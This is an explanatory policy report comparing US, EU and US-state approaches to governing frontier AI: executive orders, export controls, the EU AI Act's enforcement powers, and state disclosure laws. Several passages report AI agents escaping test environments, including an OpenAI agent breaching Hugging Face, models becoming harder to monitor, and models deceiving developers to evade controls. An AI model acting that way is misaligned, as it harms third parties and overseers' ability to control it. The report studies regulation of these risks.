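# Civilian regulation and security-agency control of frontier AI: how governments' policy tools compare

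## The policy tools and the four questions asked of each

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A single general-purpose model can write software, explain chemistry and plan a journey, whereas earlier AI products did one job each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up the working system. Customers almost never see the weights; they send questions over the internet and get answers back. By late 2026 frontier models were solving complex, multistep problems on their own and writing their own internal code, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report published by CityNews.

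Governments have mostly left the release of software to the company that made it. They give three reasons for treating frontier models differently.

One is misuse. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as easily as a defender, and one with knowledge of biology can help someone who wants to make a pathogen. US policy has concentrated on hacking. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The public evidence on biology comes largely from developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led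 to biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish how far any of the efforts would have got.

Systems can also act outside their instructions. This worry has grown with AI agents, which are models that run programs and use websites by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models. OpenAI had set the agent to practise hacking inside an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach prompted a bill to give the government shutdown powers.

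The remaining risk is theft by foreign states. A thief can steal a model by copying its weights. A slower route is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek do this (*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review). In November 2026 the US Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals (*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, Engadget, 2026).

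These risks seem to belong with different authorities. A system that ignores its instructions resembles a defective product, which civilian regulators routinely handle. Counter-intelligence officers routinely deal with theft by foreign states. Misuse falls somewhere between crime and weapons control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds two of these concerns in the June order, which treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

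### Four tools

A **statutory rule** is a duty that a legislature sets and a named authority enforces under published procedures. Under restaurant hygiene law, for example, an inspector visits a restaurant after it opens, and the owner can appeal a fine.

A **standard** is a technical specification of good practice. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. In many places, for example, a homeowner may hire an electrician who doesn't follow wiring standards, unless a building code or insurer requires compliance.

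A **licence** is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. A driving licence is a familiar example, but the approval of a new medicine is closer to what people propose for AI. Unlike a statutory rule such as hygiene law, which inspectors enforce after a restaurant has acted, a licence requires the company to wait for the authority's approval before it sells.

Under **security-agency oversight**, a security body (a defence, intelligence or homeland-security department or agency) tests, restricts or directs AI developers. Airport screening in the United States is a familiar parallel. A homeland-security agency runs it, travellers must submit to the search, and they cannot read the full rules officers use to select people for closer inspection.

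Governments combine these tools. For example, a legislature can copy a standard into a statute, and a security body can issue licences. Officials can also achieve the effect of a tool while denying that they are using it. The June order states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Yet *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources, described the administration choosing which companies could use new models early. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A comparison therefore has to consider what companies could and could not do, as well as the legal label.

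### Who holds the power, and under which law

Someone who calls AI policy "militarised" is claiming both that a security body holds the power and that the power comes from national-security law. The alternative to a security body is a civilian regulator, meaning a public authority outside defence and intelligence that enforces ordinary law. An ordinary statute sets general duties and leaves room for court review. A national-security power exists to protect the state from foreign or military threats, and usually allows wide discretion and limited court review. Neither claim implies that soldiers run AI companies, and either can be true without the other.

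| | Ordinary statute | National-security power |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian body** | California's frontier AI law: large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026: no foreign national may use two Anthropic models without a licence |
| **Security body** | The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill: the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown | Executive Order 14409: the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass a classified threshold |

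California's law took effect in January 2026, and Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, discusses it alongside newer laws in New York, Illinois and Connecticut. The same cell also includes statutes much older than frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation of leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects the FTC to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents.

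The Kill Switch Act would have a security body work under published rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers these systems to others, they must also have earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. A company could tell from its own accounts whether the bill applied.

The NSA example fits its cell less well. The NSA is the defence department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and its director uses a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. These features belong to national-security law. But developers give access voluntarily, and the order gives the NSA no power to compel it, so the example shows security control over information more than control over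 companies.

### Why the Commerce Department is a hard case

The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, administers export controls on what the National Academies call "dual use" technology, which has a legitimate civilian purpose and a possible military one. On 12 June 2026, the department used those controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

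Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds, both in security law. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company individually that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review describes the regulation as dealing with military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce applied it to the customers of a commercial chatbot.

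Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. Congress exempted export-control functions from those parts of administrative law, as the statute's text on govinfo shows. ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, wrote that licensing decisions under the predecessor law were final and unreviewable. Despite the exemption, a firm called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Harvard Law Review judged the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

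The people involved, though, were civilians. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body also inside Commerce, was responsible for assessing the models. S&P Global (2026) reported the exchange. If Kessler's account is complete, the Defense Department had less formal say over this emergency order than it has over a routine export licence.

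The episode therefore involved a civilian department acting under a security law, which puts it in the top right-hand cell of the grid. The practical consequences (a private letter, no public comment, little room for review) follow more from the law (the column) than from the type of institution (the row).

### Four yardsticks

**Enforcement** means what an authority can make a company do. It can be checked by asking whether the authority can get access to models and records, whether it can order a company to stop or change something, what the penalty is for disobeying, and whether the company can appeal. The Kill Switch Act would score high on orders and penalties, with fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises that six technology companies signed in September 2026, has no formal enforcement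 mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Written penalties can understate an authority's strength. The June order imposes no penalties, but Kessler told the same House hearing that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's voluntary path. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the government would likely use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate, according to Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. A threat to use another tool's powers should count toward the score if officials have openly stated the link or acted on it, but not if pressure is only suspected.

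**Speed** covers both how long a power takes to create and how long it takes to use. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a testing framework, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the 1 August deadline. Developers then give the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it. The Commerce letter required no new power, because the statute had existed since 2018. Commerce sent the letter shortly after Anthropic released the models, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). It ended when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

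The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would create a civilian regulator. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, a delay that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill's biggest problem. But emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Much of security bodies' apparent speed may therefore come from powers that legislators granted years earlier, and legislators could give a civilian regulator a fast emergency power too.

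**Expertise** covers staff who understand the models, clearances to read secret intelligence, and access to the models themselves. An authority can have one and lack the others. Kessler's bureau could issue the order but relied on CAISI for the technical judgement. Opponents of regulation assert that the federal government could never afford the talent it would need. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI* reports this argument without endorsing it. The claim is hard to test as it stands. Better measures of expertise are staff numbers, days of access before release, and whether testers see a model's inner workings or only its answers. By these measures the SAFE bill is ambitious, since it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Two rival bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

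In international relations, **securitisation** is the process by which people present an issue as a grave threat that justifies exceptional measures, and others accept that claim. Acceptance is hard to observe directly, but three of its effects on policy are easier to see.

Secrecy is the plainest sign of securitisation. The administration has kept its testing framework confidential, and CBS News found that neither officials nor companies have to publish results or even say whether a company took part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* contrasts this with medicines and cars, which governments do not test in secret, but accepts that knowledge of offensive hacking is worth keeping private. De Mooy offers a way to separate necessary secrecy from the rest. For decades, export rules have published the threshold at which they apply, such as the key length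 of an encryption product, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. An AI threshold could also be published, so a secret threshold is stronger evidence of securitisation than a secret test.

Discretion is how much officials can decide case by case. De Mooy's signs of a constrained process are published thresholds, bounded timelines, legible outcomes and accountability. An outsider can look for each.

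Narrowing of scope is easier to miss. It can be measured by comparing the risks officials name with the risks their tests can detect. The June order defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability alone, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The September accord also covers biological and chemical threats, so the White House did not omit them from the order out of ignorance.

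### US policy in December 2026

As of October, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), and Congress has not passed one since. Through 2025 the Trump administration worked mainly to remove regulation. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes the June order as keeping that hostility to regulation while adding a security programme that relies on voluntary cooperation.

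On 3 December the accord's six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House body that handles the accord, the "Super Intelligence Force", includes both civilian and security officials. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its remit includes outreach to consumers and religious organisations. The chairman of the FTC is a vice chair.

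For now, binding duties come from state laws. California's law is in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Congress may change this. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three leading proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require a licence before release. The Kill Switch Act would give its powers to Homeland Security instead. Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry, and lawmakers have not yet agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws.

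## The European Union's AI Act: binding rules and a civilian regulator

The AI Act is a European Union regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state. Most of its rules depend on how an AI system is used. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counts as "high-risk" and carries duties that a spam filter does not. The chapter that matters most to frontier developers covers general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them.

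National authorities enforce much of the Act, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on models, and that it must entrust this work to its AI Office. The Office has no military or intelligence role and works from a published statute, so the Act belongs in the same cell of the grid as California's law.

### Which models the rules cover

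Article 53 requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that some open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties, but only if their models pose no "systemic risk".

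The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for classification as a systemic-risk model once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ of them every second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days.

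Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, because an efficient developer could build a dangerous model below the threshold and a wasteful one could cross it with a harmless model. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria listed by the Future of Life Institute include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it handles. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold.

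The EU threshold is crude but public, so a company can tell from its own records whether it has passed 10²⁵ operations, which it cannot do with the NSA director's classified benchmark under the US order of June 2026. The EU test also isn't limited to one kind of threat, whereas the American one is tied to hacking.

Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk. According to the full text archived in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), developers must:

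- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it doesn't need a licence to release the model. Article 55 doesn't specify who does the testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. However, the explicit commitment to outside testers is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to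 show compliance.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers range from requesting information to taking a model off the market. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

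If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission examine the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, which is intrusive. Officials can ask for the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can also ask for every level of access the developer's employees have, and for the ability to change the system's state while they interact with it. They can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what they tested. On paper, this is deeper access than the US order provides, because the Commission can compel it.

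Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined.

The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This gives a civilian regulator the kind of emergency power that people tend to associate with security agencies.

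The Commission's power to order interim measures has limits that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did not have. The Commission must first make a prima facie, or provisional, finding that the company has infringed the Act, so it could not use the power against a dangerous model whose developer had met every duty. The power's legal basis is also open to question, because the Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that concern evaluations and fines, and the Act's own provisions on models do not mention interim measures. A company that received such an order could argue that the Commission had given itself the power.

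### The developer's rights

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents cited in the findings, with other firms' business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted but may not share the contents with the company. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents.

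A company can object to an independent expert who has ties to a competitor. For measures short of a fine, Article 94 applies a safeguard from EU product law that gives the company at least ten working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to fine a company, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Court proceedings stop it from running.

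A company facing a US export-control order has few of these rights, but the EU's safeguards slow enforcement. The EU can't impose a fine within days of an incident, and a company that contests every step could probably delay a fine for years.

### How large a fine can be

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the grounds for a fine. The Commission can punish a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an Article 91 request or answers it misleadingly, ignores an Article 93 measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*).

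| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

For the firm with €100 million in turnover, 3% is only €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies. For the firm with €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. The two limits are equal at €500 million in turnover, and below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so a small developer wouldn't automatically face the maximum.

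A €600 million fine might not change a large developer's behaviour, because the company might accept it to release a model ahead of a rival. Losing access to the EU market would probably worry the company more, so Article 93 and the interim measures are the stronger threats.

### Five years to create, three weeks to use

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament voted for it on 13 March 2024 (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024)), and it entered into force that August. Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

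The five-year total overstates how long it takes to regulate frontier models. The 2021 proposal came before ChatGPT and had no chapter on general-purpose models, so lawmakers added one during negotiations. Two of the five years were also grace periods that lawmakers chose to give companies. A legislature could shorten these, but companies would then have little time to prepare before the rules were enforced.

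The AI Office sent its first requests for information soon after gaining its powers, probably on 24 August 2026, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. Some requests dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material. The Commission at first refused to name any recipient, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

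The AI Office's August letters appear to have been binding, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Requests about models rest on Article 91, and under Article 101 a company can be fined for failing to comply with one. The separate rules for AI systems do let a company decline to answer a simple request.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. In one of them, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The companies replied on 24 November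 (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission intended to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced formal proceedings, found an infringement or imposed a fine, although some outlets had described an "investigation" as early as October.

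### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The agents escaped during internal tests, so several lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This makes practical sense, because the harm to a company whose property an agent damages is the same whether or not the agent was on sale. However, the exemption depends on whether a model has gone on the market, and a model that escapes during testing hasn't been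 put on sale.

Bloomberg's sources describe a different theory, that the fault was poor risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's *development*. That word would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. But Article 55 applies to the provider of a model with systemic risk, and a company could argue that it does not yet "provide" an unreleased model. The theory is easier to apply if the agents ran on a model already on sale.

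The companies may also have a defence based on timing. The Hugging Face breach happened in July 2026, after the duties had begun but before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

If the courts side with the companies, the Act will leave a large gap, because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't yet released. The AI Office could question the company about its older, released models but not about an unreleased one that was causing damage.

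### What the AI Office knows

EU lawmakers had concerns about the AI Office's capacity. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, tells the Commission to give the Office adequate money and equipment and enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. It sets no number of posts and leaves the level of resources to the normal budget process. The law also gives the Office more work, including supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms.

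The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and an alert can lead to a designation or an evaluation. The panel is valuable for judging evidence, but it doesn't replace full-time staff who can run tests.

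In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments for testing models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the meantime, the Office could still demand a developer's weights and appoint outside evaluators.

The Commission's knowledge of incidents is also incomplete. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the reports the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a stronger duty to report would not fix the problem, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

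### The exclusion for defence and national security

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. The article also does not change member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so a developer that sells a chatbot both to the public and to a defence ministry must still follow the Act for the public product. A targeting system made only for an army is outside the Act. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, which suggests that the developer of a commercial model keeps its Article 53 and 55 duties even when an army builds a weapon on top of the model. A defence ministry that trained a model for itself and never put it on the market would have no such duties.

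The Act creates no duty to report accidents involving purely military systems and gives the AI Office no right to test them. Any supervision of these systems must come from national law, the military's own rules or international law. The Act also doesn't prevent a member state from using its security powers against an AI company on its territory, and it leaves open how much control security bodies should have outside the commercial market.

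The exclusion also limits what the Office can learn. National governments hold the intelligence on how hostile states steal or misuse models, and the Act does not oblige them to share it. The NSA has a clear advantage in access to this kind of intelligence.

European officials do describe powerful AI models as a threat. Virkkunen has warned that they could fall into the hands of terrorists or help people develop biological weapons. But so far the Commission has responded with questionnaires under a published law. The Act shows little securitisation by the signs set out earlier (secrecy, discretion and narrowing of scope).

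### The complaint that the Act is slow and burdensome

EU lawmakers have conceded part of this complaint. The Omnibus states that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It therefore postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028.

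The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The official admission about burden is weak evidence against the model rules because it concerns a different part of the Act that covers far more companies. The model rules were also less exposed to those delays, since the Commission enforces them centrally and a code of practice was ready in July 2025.

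The Commission replies that the law works and can keep up. Virkkunen argues that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the scientific panel's advice will keep enforcement up to date. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called it "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration, because lawmakers had just postponed the high-risk rules and the Commission's only reported enforcement of the model rules was a set of letters.

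Others complain that the Act demands too little. Several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, urging them to use every enforcement measure, up to fines and market removal. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. To apply the computing threshold, for example, the Commission relies mainly on companies to report how much computing they used. Access under Article 92 could help the Office check such claims, so its testing capacity matters more than the size of its fines.

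Donald Trump objects on different grounds, accusing the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would intensify that dispute. The August requests also went to Chinese firms, which is evidence against his accusation, though both companies facing possible proceedings are American.

The Omnibus tightened the Act in one respect by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That percentage is more than twice the maximum for a frontier developer that fails to control the risks of its most powerful model.

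## American state laws: disclosure, incident reports and audits

With no comprehensive federal law on AI, American states have written their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws give officials much less power than the EU's AI Act does. None of them lets a state official examine a model, delay its release or recall it. Large developers must publish their plans for managing the gravest risks, report serious incidents, and pay a penalty if they break their own plans.

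### One template, three versions

As enacted, *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025), *S. 8828* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

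New York's governor signed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement follows California's law almost word for word in places. It drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

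| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
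| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Who can sue for penalties** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

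The Illinois agency that receives the state's reports does much the same job as California's emergency office, though it has "homeland security" in its name. It collects reports and fees under a published statute, and it cannot order a company to change a model.

### Companies write the rules they must follow

The main document is the "frontier AI framework", which a large developer must write, publish and follow. It describes how the company decides whether a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors.

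The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which all three laws define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The contribution must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition is broader than the hacking test in the US order of June 2026.

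None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. If a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model, the company breaks the law by skipping the test, but a rival that never made the promise can skip it without penalty. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. New York's law reduces that incentive slightly because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A company can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

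Developers must publish a separate transparency report for each new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Developers can publish the report when they release the model, so officials may have no time to read it before customers start using the model.

The laws also cover models that companies use only internally, while the EU Act may not. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company can ask for a different schedule, though in California it only has to choose a reasonable one and notify the state.

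Military use is mostly outside these laws, as it is in the EU. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### Many serious incidents would not count

The difference between 15 days and 72 hours looks important, but the definition of a "critical safety incident" probably matters more. It covers:

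- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

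Under this definition, a developer would not have to report that a foreign government had copied a model's weights unless somebody was hurt. If an AI agent broke into another company's network, the developer would probably have to report it only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or the agent had also deceived its developer in the way described. Security officials worry most about events like these, and a state could fail to learn of them even if every company obeyed the law.

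All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the states must publish anonymised totals each year, California from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Civilian regulation therefore also involves some secrecy, although the thresholds and procedures in these laws are public.

Employees are another source of information. California and Illinois bar developers from punishing staff who work on these risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets these employees sue over retaliation. These protections could matter a great deal, because the attorney general otherwise relies heavily on what the company chooses to write down.

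### What a $1 million penalty can deter

The maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The penalty would be about 0.0015% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.95 billion, almost 2,000 times as much.

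An attorney general could allege several violations at once, and SB 53 does not specify how to count them. But even a hundred violations would cost at most $100 million, or 0.15% of that revenue, so the fine alone would deter very little.

Companies may still obey the laws. If a state's attorney general sues, the company may have to hand over internal emails and let its staff be questioned under oath during discovery. Those documents could embarrass the company and help people who sue it under other laws. A court finding that a developer lied about catastrophic risk might also drive away valuable customers such as banks and governments. It is hard to know how strong these pressures are, and until January, California's attorney general is the only one of the three who can test them.

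The penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model above the threshold. It would have to report incidents, but it would not face the million-dollar penalty for failing to.

### Registering auditors is different from licensing models

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an outside check on whether a company follows its framework. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make the auditor read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish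 a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor judges whether the developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

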